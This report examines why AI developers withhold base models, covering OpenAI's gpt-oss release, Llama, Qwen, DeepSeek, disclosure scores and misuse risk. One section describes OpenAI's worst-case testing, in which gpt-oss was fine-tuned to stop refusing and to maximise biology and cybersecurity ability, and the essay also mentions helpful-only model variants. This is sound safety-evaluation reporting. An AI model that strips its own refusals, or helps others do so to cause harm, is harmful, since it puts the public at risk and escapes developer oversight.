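On February 3, 2025, OpenAI reopened applications to its Researcher Access Program "after making updates". The program's page lists up to $1,000 in credits for OpenAI's hosted models. The credits last 12 months and work only with "publicly available models", which excludes the GPT-4 base model. New applicants therefore seem to have lost their way to get access to the model when the program reopened, if not before.

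No public record shows whether or when OpenAI cut off researchers who already had access. The company does not appear to have announced an end date, and some researchers may have kept their access after it stopped taking new requests.

Researchers could presumably have spent their credits on the much weaker davinci-002 and babbage-002 while those were available. Since those models became unavailable, the credits don't appear to have covered any base model.

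The newer program is at least clearer about who can apply. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, updated in 2026, applicants must currently be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine, and judges whether the proposal fits its priorities. It reviews applications four times a year.

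OpenAI's priorities may affect which research it supports. Its grants page lists interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and the question of how to extract hidden knowledge from a model. Its 2026 application page instead lists subjects such as the economic effects of AI and how people interact with it. Researchers can suggest other topics on the grants page, but credits for a hosted assistant are of limited use to anyone studying what a model learns from pretraining alone.

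OpenAI has a larger program for academics in other fields. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (July 2026) reports that participants get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account and can invite four collaborators from their institution. A year of Pro at that price costs $2,400, more than twice the maximum research credit. The first 10,000 participants were due to start that summer, and the rest through 2027.

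This program offers OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at its launch, but no base model. It is meant for people who want help with mathematics or science, and an assistant is usually the better tool for them. Axios notes that the program is not aimed at people who study AI itself.

OpenAI still makes special arrangements for some researchers. A separate life-sciences program lets selected institutions use models that give more detailed answers on biology that could have both helpful and harmful uses. OpenAI considers an institution's safety and security controls before granting access, monitors use afterward, and still blocks answers related to weapons. The program provides an assistant with looser limits rather than a base model, but it shows that OpenAI is willing to offer vetted users something it withholds from the public.

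Many AI researchers want more than hosted access. Axios reports that a central request is for model weights and training data, and that OpenAI and Anthropic say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. Access to the GPT-4 base model never included the weights, so that reason cannot explain why new access ended.

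## What do closed developers offer in place of base models?

Closed developers mostly offer post-trained models, which people use through an app or a paid service. Some also let customers fine-tune these models, and a few have published weights. The table shows what five large US developers offered in December 2026.

| Developer | Base model on its servers | Base weights for download | What outsiders get instead |
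|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None on its ordinary service since September 2026 | GPT-2 (2019). None for gpt-oss, with no public statement of the reason in its announcement or model card | Post-trained models, the gpt-oss weights, and fine-tuning for some existing customers until January 2027 |
| Anthropic | None known | None known | Post-trained Claude models |
| Google | None known for Gemini | None known for Gemini, but pretrained Gemma models are public | Post-trained Gemini models, and post-trained Gemma weights |
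| xAI | None known | Grok-1 (2024) | Post-trained Grok models, and the weights of Grok-2 |
| Meta (newer closed models) | None known | None known for these models, unlike the earlier Llama models | Post-trained models |

"None known" refers to public offers and does not rule out private arrangements.

Customers of the same company do not always get the same models. OpenAI is retiring a preview model for cybersecurity work in February 2027 and advises users to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you." The wording implies that some customers have access to stronger cybersecurity models than others.

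A few outside evaluators get access to models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has made helpful-only versions of several models, including o3, ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss, to measure what they can do when they don't refuse. It kept the altered gpt-oss weights private, but SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested a non-refusing version. Such a version still follows instructions, unlike a base model, so its poor answers are more likely than a base model's to reflect a lack of ability.

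### Gemini and Gemma

Google is the clearest exception among the closed developers. It keeps Gemini on its own servers but publishes the weights of Gemma, a separate family of smaller models, in both pretrained and post-trained versions. Researchers have used these pairs to study what post-training changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared the two versions of Gemma 3, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) did the same with Gemma 4.

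*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from Gemma, Ministral and two generations of Qwen, with 3 billion to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The researchers gave each model k attempts at a problem and checked whether at least one was right. When k was large, the base models caught up with the post-trained models, even when the post-trained models used their optional thinking mode.

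Some arithmetic helps explain how this can happen. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A post-trained model may solve far more of a test's problems on its first attempt, but if it keeps making the same mistake on one of them, further attempts won't help much.

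Outsiders can't run this comparison on Gemini because they have access only to the post-trained model. Gemma is an imperfect substitute because it is a separate family of smaller models. Google also publishes fewer intermediate versions than some other developers do. *Represented but misread* could follow the open research models OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 through each stage of post-training because their developers had published those versions. For Gemma 3, it compared only the pretrained and final versions.

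### Grok-1 and its successor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, far more than any Gemma model in the comparison above. The published version dates from the end of pretraining in October 2023, before any tuning for conversation, so it is a base model in the full sense.

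xAI did not do the same with the next model. When it published the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, it released a post-trained version under a more restrictive licence. Grok-1 therefore shows that a company selling a hosted assistant can also publish a large base model, but it is weak evidence of a lasting policy. It is also more than two years old, which limits what it can tell researchers about the models xAI sells now.

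### The release of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, on core reasoning tests. The larger model can run on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 GB. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, as xAI had for Grok-1.

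Altman had signalled a change of direction months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, he admitted OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in how it opened its models to developers. But OpenAI still kept much private, including the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

OpenAI also published only the finished reasoning versions of its gpt-oss models, not the base versions. It pretrained the models on trillions of tokens before applying supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning, so it must have had a base version of each at some point. In April 2026, the models displayed on OpenAI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still included no base version. By then OpenAI had added two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which check content against a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI made these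 by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so they are a further step away from a base model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or to become better at causing harm, without OpenAI being able to add safeguards or revoke access.

Testing a model only as released could therefore badly understate the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to act as an attacker instead, one with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. It then trained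 versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered models did not reach that level in either field.

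Several of the biology tests asked models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures or to supply practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI compared the models, including its hosted model o3, with human experts:

| Test | Expert score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Published laboratory procedures with errors added | 42% for the median expert, 54% for experts' combined answers | All scored below both |
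| Unpublished procedures with errors added | 36.4% at the 80th percentile of experts | All scored below this |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile of experts, 80% for experts' combined answers | All scored above the first figure and none above the second |

The models already outscored most experts on one test of knowledge but were still worse at fixing experiments. The comparisons with experts are rough because only 12 scientists set the standard on the unpublished procedures and 19 on the published ones. The tests also use written questions, so they cannot show how much a novice would accomplish in a laboratory.

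In cybersecurity, the altered model came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. But no model tested, including the altered one, could complete an attack on a simulated network, even with hints. OpenAI considered o3 below the High level in both fields.

Wallace and colleagues found that the altered biology model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it was one point ahead. The two models had similar average scores on SecureBio's automated tests, but according to the model card, SecureBio found o3 better in overall reliability and depth.

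OpenAI also considered the marginal risk, for which the evidence is less clear. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. On most tests, at least one of these scored close to the unaltered gpt-oss. But the altered version was generally the strongest open model, and on the unpublished procedures both versions of gpt-oss beat the others by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little, but not much, to what people could do in biology with open models.

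That comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, because the researchers did not put the other models through the same harmful training. But OpenAI notes that better tools or techniques could have elicited more capability from all the models.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

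Outside reactions were fairly positive, with some reservations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected several in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the use of fine-tuning and outside feedback, but pointed out that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models and then dropped the commitment.

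Mowshowitz was more worried about the comparison with other open models. If each developer may release something slightly more capable than what is already public, small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. This is a serious weakness in relying on marginal risk alone, although OpenAI also used its High threshold as a fixed limit.

The results cover the models of August 2025 and do not show that later open models are equally safe. OpenAI is due to retire o3, the main comparison model, on December 11, 2026.

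### Why did OpenAI leave out the base versions?

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement or model card why it released no base versions. Its worst-case tests started from the finished reasoning model, and it reported no tests of a base version, so it gave no evidence that releasing one would have added to the danger.

The tests even give some reason to doubt it. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals while keeping the reasoning model's abilities, so an attacker with the published weights could get a model that complies with harmful requests and can also reason and use tools. A base version would lack the refusal training too, but the attacker would have to do more work to make it equally useful.

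OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, which would have affected a base version as well. This seems to have had little effect on ability, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. But these are different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

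In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka regretted the absence of base versions, which are valuable starting points for research on reasoning methods. He guessed that they were missing because OpenAI had designed the release mainly for industry. This fits OpenAI's statement that its early partners, including the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, were exploring uses such as running the models on their own premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data.

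The technical design fits this explanation too. OpenAI used a compressed number format for most of the weights during post-training, which lets the larger model fit on one chip. Raschka estimates it would need about 240 GB of memory without compression. A base version from before post-training might therefore have been much harder to run, though OpenAI could presumably have compressed it separately.

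But OpenAI avoided training the models to make their chains of thought look acceptable, partly so that researchers could study whether reading this reasoning helps catch misbehaviour. That helps research on finished reasoning models, but not on pretraining.

Turing Post (2025), an AI newsletter, instead saw the decision as a way to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. With a base version, competitors could add their own post-training to OpenAI's pretraining, or compare the base and finished versions to see what OpenAI's post-training had changed. But Mowshowitz argued that competitors could already train their own models on gpt-oss's output and use its visible reasoning to work out some of OpenAI's methods. Withholding the base versions would therefore have protected only part of what OpenAI knew. Both explanations are guesses about OpenAI's motives.

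VentureBeat (2025) reported that less than two weeks after the release of gpt-oss-20b, the researcher Jack Morris published a version that behaves much like a base model. Others disputed calling it a base model, and Morris said he had not recovered the original weights.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

Customers who use OpenAI's hosted models are also losing the ability to fine-tune them. OpenAI is closing the self-serve service in stages:

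| Date | Who can no longer start fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never used the service |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a model they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the model it came from, which OpenAI calls the "base model" even when it is a post-trained assistant. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the models fine-tuned from them, on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last stage of the closure.

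The closure applies to the self-serve service, so OpenAI may still make private arrangements with some customers. Others can fine-tune gpt-oss on their own or rented hardware, but they would again start from a model that OpenAI has already trained to reason and to refuse some requests.

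## Who publishes base weights, and why?

Many of the strongest base models that anyone can download come from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. None of these companies has published a base version of every model it has made. Their main releases of base weights were:

| Base models | Released | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Noncommercial research, for approved applicants |
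| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Meta's own, commercial use allowed with limits |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Meta's own, with looser limits |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | DeepSeek's own model licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | Meta's own |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Six sizes from 0.6 to 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 671 billion | MIT |
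| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 671 billion | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4 preview | Spring 2026 | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion | MIT |

The MIT licence, like Apache 2.0, allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. Llama 4, the DeepSeek models and some Qwen models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They therefore need less computation than their total size suggests, but they still need enough memory to hold all the weights.

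### Llama

Meta announced the first LLaMA models on February 24, 2023. It released only base versions and decided case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could download them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta kept vetting applicants, but people could now download the weights without applying.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 far more widely, in base and chat versions, and allowed commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which mainly affected Meta's largest rivals. The licence also banned using Llama 2's output to improve other language models. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it needed more time to test the model for harmful behaviour.

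Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, in July 2024, again with a base version. Meta had pretrained it on more than 15 trillion tokens and presented it as the first open model to rival the best closed ones. Meta also dropped its ban on using the output to train other models, as long as developers put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, each with a base version. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model with nearly two trillion parameters. By August, Meta had delayed Behemoth's release and suggested that it might not publish its future "superintelligence" models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta has since introduced closed models.

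### Qwen

Alibaba has published more sizes of base model than Meta, but it has been less consistent about its largest models. In September 2024, it released base versions of all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 in eight sizes, but only six came with a base version:

| Qwen3 model | Base version published? |
|---|---|
| 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | Yes |
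| 30B-A3B (3 billion parameters active per token) | Yes |
| 32B | No |
| 235B-A22B (22 billion active) | No |

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gives test scores for both missing base models, so the company had them. The report does not explain why they were withheld, but only these two models went through Alibaba's full post-training process. Alibaba published the base versions of the six smaller models, which it post-trained more cheaply by having them imitate the output of those two.

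The next generation also included some published base versions. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-4B-Base to test whether AI agents could carry out post-training on their own.

Alibaba then kept the largest Qwen4 model entirely closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max, announced on November 16, has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's own services. Stan contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed. The Chinese news report *阿里正式发布Qwen4* (TMTPost) adds that Alibaba would publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in stages.

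Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December under the Apache 2.0 licence. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for coding and for running on a user's own hardware. Since Qwen3, Alibaba has added "Base" to the names of its base models. This name lacks that label, so the model is presumably post-trained, though a base version may still follow.

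### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has been the most consistent of the three at publishing the base versions of its largest models. It released DeepSeek-V3-Base on December 26, 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024). It put the V3 weights under a separate model licence, which allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses, then moved to the simpler MIT licence in 2025.

DeepSeek made its next base model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, by training the V3 base model on another 839 billion tokens, using long documents. It then published a base version of the experimental V3.2 model under the MIT licence it had adopted for V3.1.

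For the V4 preview, DeepSeek pretrained two new models on more than 32 trillion tokens and published both base versions. The larger, V4-Pro-Base, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but it uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest that V4-Pro-Base has much of the knowledge of the finished, post-trained V4-Pro. Given 25 worked examples, the base model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions. The post-trained model scored 45.0% when it answered without reasoning first and 57.9% at its highest reasoning effort. The worked examples make these scores only roughly comparable. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test that involves more reasoning, the base model scored 73.5% and the post-trained model scored between 82.9% and 87.5%.

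Few people download the base versions. In May 2026, DeepSeek's Hugging Face collection page showed about 11,400 recent downloads of V4-Pro-Base and 2.97 million of V4-Pro. The smaller V4-Flash-Base had 11,900, compared with 1.72 million for its post-trained version. Download counts are a poor measure of users because automated systems can fetch the same files many times, but repeat downloads alone can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Low usage was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring its hosted base models, but it matters less to a company that only has to offer the files for download.

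DeepSeek has since replaced the preview with an official V4-Pro release under the same MIT licence (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*), and in October it released V4.1 Flash 1017 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). No new base version is known for either.

### When open weights come without a base version

Some developers publish a post-trained model without its base model. Alibaba did this with its two largest Qwen3 models, OpenAI with gpt-oss, and Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, with Command R in 2024.

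In other cases, a missing base version means little because the developer has already published it. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 only as a 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. It attributed the improvement to better post-training, and the Llama 3.1 base model of the same size was still available to download. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 without a new base version because it had built R1 on V3-Base, which outsiders could already download and compare with R1. The base model for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 may also be public already, if DeepSeek repeated only the post-training.

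No such comparison is possible for Qwen3-235B-A22B or gpt-oss-120b. People can fine-tune either model but cannot recover the exact model that existed before post-training.

Developers rarely explain these omissions. One exception is Meta, which gave a safety reason for holding back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it withheld both the base and chat versions. Arguments about the dangers of open weights cannot by themselves explain why a developer would publish a capable post-trained model and keep only its base version private.

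### The reasons developers give

Companies usually defend open weights in general rather than base weights in particular. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest commercial case for open weights in a July 2024 letter published with Llama 3.1. His main concern was that Meta's AI products could come to depend on a competitor's closed model, as its phone apps had depended on Apple's platform, where Apple could charge fees and block features.

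In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued that outside developers would improve Llama and build tools for it, which Meta could then use. Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so it would give up little revenue by releasing them. In 2023 remarks quoted in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), he said that Meta did not expect much revenue from Llama in the near term but planned to build the technology into all its products. In early 2024, he told investors that open releases also helped Meta recruit, because researchers like to work on widely used systems.

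DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, likewise told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that openness helped attract talented people and was more a matter of culture than of business. In a policy published on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek instead emphasised public benefits. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company argued that open weights speed up academic research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders examine how a model behaves.

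There is good evidence that open weights attract users. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Llama and 160,000 derived from Qwen. But most people who want a working assistant can start from a post-trained model, so adoption is a weak reason to publish the base version too.

A stronger reason is the hope that outsiders will improve the model, since researchers who want to try a different kind of post-training need a model that has not already been through the developer's. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, agents started from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model and produced a version that scored 41.2% on a programming test, compared with 37.4% for Alibaba's post-trained version. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the agents raised the average score on seven tests from 28.1 to 54.5, still well short of the 66.5 for Alibaba's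 version. Both Alibaba and its competitors can learn from such results.

Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3 base models but not the largest ones, perhaps partly because of who would use them. Small base models are useful to researchers with limited hardware. The largest ones would mainly have helped organisations with enough computing power to post-train them, some of which compete with Alibaba. Alibaba hasn't confirmed that it reasoned this way.

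### Do followers gain more from openness than leaders?

Economists have tried to explain why profit-seeking companies give away models that cost millions of dollars to train. Habibi treats the decision as a choice between selling access now and letting outsiders improve the technology faster. A company with a large lead can charge for access because customers have no equally good free alternative. Without that lead, it would earn less from selling access, so it gives up less by publishing the weights.

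Habibi tested part of this account on past model releases. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model for every 10 points by which it beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, other factors being equal. These are correlations, and the paper dates from January 2025, before much of the recent growth in Chinese open models.

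The size of a company's other business also matters in Habibi's theory. A small company with few products has little use for a better model except to sell access to it. A company that owned nearly all the products that could use a language model would have such large resources that outside help would add little. Companies in between have the most to gain, because they can use outsiders' improvements in many of their own products. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group, since so many industries can use language models.

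Meta's early releases fit the part of the theory about company size. Meta could use better models in its social networks and advertising, and it had no large business selling access to them. The releases fit less well with the idea that being ahead makes a company less likely to release its models. Llama 3.1 405B was ahead of most open models when Meta published it, and close to the best closed ones.

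Meta later became more cautious about releasing its models, which is harder to explain. By mid-2025, models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had overtaken Llama on many tests. If a company publishes because it has fallen behind, Meta should have become more willing to release its models.

There are several ways to reconcile this with the theory. Meta was hiring heavily for a new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025, and it may have been planning for models it expected to lead the field. The theory would then be about a company's expected lead, which outsiders cannot measure. Once other companies were giving away strong models, Meta also had less need to publish its own to avoid depending on OpenAI or Google. Its competitors had also benefited from its work. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama's weights and design before developing their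 own models.

Meta itself gave a different reason. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. AI Frontiers, which opposes this kind of precaution, observes that OpenAI and Meta had reached the same position from opposite directions. Both were willing to publish models behind the frontier but keep their most capable ones closed.

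Alibaba's recent choices fit the economic account better. It charges for Qwen4-Max, which narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test and trailed it on another, but gives away smaller models. It also runs a large cloud business, so it can earn money when customers rent its hardware to run the free models.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy shows why commercial and safety motives are hard to separate. It compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The result determines what DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights:

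| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Its standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | A risk analysis, safety measures, tests without external safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and documented evidence that the model is safely below DeepSeek's limits for unacceptable risk |

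DeepSeek approves hosted access separately, so it may sell access to a model whose weights it keeps. The comparison with the best open model is close to the one Habibi used to predict which models companies would keep closed. A model far ahead of its open rivals is worth more as a paid service and may add more danger if DeepSeek publishes it, so commercial and safety motives would both lead DeepSeek to withhold the weights.

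ChinaTechNews describes the levels as based on a model's abilities, with no separate category for base models. DeepSeek will remove its hosted service's filters before testing a model for release. But the post-trained model will still have its refusal training, so testing it may miss some of what people could do with the base model.

Governments may eventually limit these choices. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected Chinese restrictions since DeepSeek released R1, yet the releases have continued. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models internationally. Brand and Lambert thought many people had overreacted, because the proposal would automatically approve open-source technology, but they noted that China could later use the same system to regulate its AI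 industry.

### What base weights do not reveal

A company can publish a base model while disclosing very little about how it built the model. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measured how much developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 releases from 17 model families. It used 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led assessment of AI companies. Fifteen criteria concern the origin, processing and contents of the training data. The others cover computing resources, training methods, dependence on other models, and overlap between the training data and the tests used to judge the model.

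The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 criteria. The 14 fully open ones, whose developers had also published substantial training code and data or the means to reproduce them, averaged 16.07. Every fully open release met at least 14 criteria, while the best open-weight release met 10. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because some criteria give credit for publishing what makes a release fully open.

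The changes over time are more revealing. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten families and found that scores fell in 11 of 24 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The scores for several families were:

| Family | Releases, in order | Scores out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 2, 3.1 | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen | 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| DeepSeek | LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
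| OLMo | 1, 2, 3 | 15, 17, 17 |
| Marin | 8B, 32B | 16, 16 |

DeepSeek's score halved and its account of pretraining became less complete while it adopted a more permissive licence and published much larger base models. Meta named the sources of LLaMA's training data and gave each one's share, but it did not provide an equivalent breakdown for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1.

A lower score does not prove that a company became more secretive. Islam and Zaman gave no credit for information in an earlier report unless the developer made clear that it still applied, and partial information could score zero. They used ChatGPT for the first round of scoring. Both researchers then checked every score, but the second could see the first's decisions. Since they generally included only models with a technical report, they may have left out some of the worst-documented releases.

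Missing information about training data limits what people can learn from base weights. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the criterion for disclosing the size of the training data, but none met the criterion for disclosing its mix of subjects. None of the 41 releases fully met the criterion for disclosing overlap between training and test data, although some developers had reported overlap for particular tests.

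DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base scored almost twice as high on SimpleQA-Verified as V3.2-Base, which scored 28.3%. V4-Pro-Base is larger and may have had more room to store facts; V4-Flash-Base, which is smaller than V3.2-Base, scored only 30.1%. DeepSeek may also have chosen better training data, or the data may have contained some of the test's questions and answers. Researchers cannot tell which of these explanations is right from the weights and scores alone.

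Researchers can check whether a model reproduces a particular book or news article, but a failed attempt does not show that the text was absent from its training data.

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's base weights together with the training data, the code and versions saved during training, which makes such questions easier to answer. The researchers in the "chicken" experiment could not have edited the training data and retrained the model if they had only had the final base weights.

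Marin, an open project led by Stanford researchers, goes further by planning and recording its experiments in public. It has also published detailed retrospectives on training its 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter base models, so outsiders can see the decisions the team made as well as the finished result.

Even these projects don't report everything. OLMo 3 met three criteria that OLMo 2 had not, but it missed three that OLMo 2 had met, including one on how much computing the final training run used. Their total scores were therefore the same. None of the 14 fully open releases adequately reported the mix of languages in its data, although researchers could often work it out from the data.

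OLMo and Marin models are also much smaller than the largest open-weight models. The biggest base model from either project has 32 billion parameters, one-fiftieth of V4-Pro-Base's total. Researchers who need to trace a behaviour back to its training data will usually have to study a smaller model, because they know little about what went into the most capable one.

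## How far does the risk of misuse explain withholding?

The safety case for withholding a base model is that it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests but already has much of the knowledge and skill of the assistant that the developer makes from it. Someone who wants to cause harm should therefore get more help from the base model than from the assistant.

Research broadly supports the first two steps. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), pretraining gives a model extensive knowledge and ability, but the web contains so much undesirable material that the model may also leak private information or describe illegal activities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge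 is hard to remove later. The last step is less certain, because what a harmful user gains depends on whether the developer hosts the base model or publishes it, and on what alternatives that person has.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

In a March 2024 comment to a US government agency studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) recalled that in 2019 it had not been sure whether GPT-2 would help people write phishing emails. It released a small version first and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. This helped pay for its research, but OpenAI also considered it "inherently safer" because it could adjust access if harmful uses emerged.

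GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both base models, so OpenAI's original safety argument was for hosting a base model rather than publishing its weights. The company did this for years.

The rest of the comment concerns weights in general. OpenAI said it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI also warned that a malicious user with the weights can often remove safeguards. But it said removing them had "limited consequences" at the time, because it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky. Its study had concluded that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk of helping people create biological threats.

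By then, OpenAI had kept the GPT-4 base model off general sale for a year. Fear of a catastrophe therefore only weakly explains why OpenAI kept it off sale in 2024. But OpenAI may have worried about more ordinary abuse, such as fraud or harassment, and it knew less about GPT-4's risks in March 2023 than a year later.

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that he opposed such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that more capable open models may be riskier than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn." He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and wrote that these tests should settle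 whether open models are in fact more dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic's Amodei were both discussing weights in general. Neither company gave a reason why a developer would withhold a base model but sell or publish the assistant made from it.

Closed developers also stand to benefit from tighter scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes, so safety may not be their only motive. But OpenAI signed an industry letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

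### Are base models easier to misuse?

Base models do refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base models it tested refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. Still, a model that complies with about half of harmful requests offers little protection against a persistent user.

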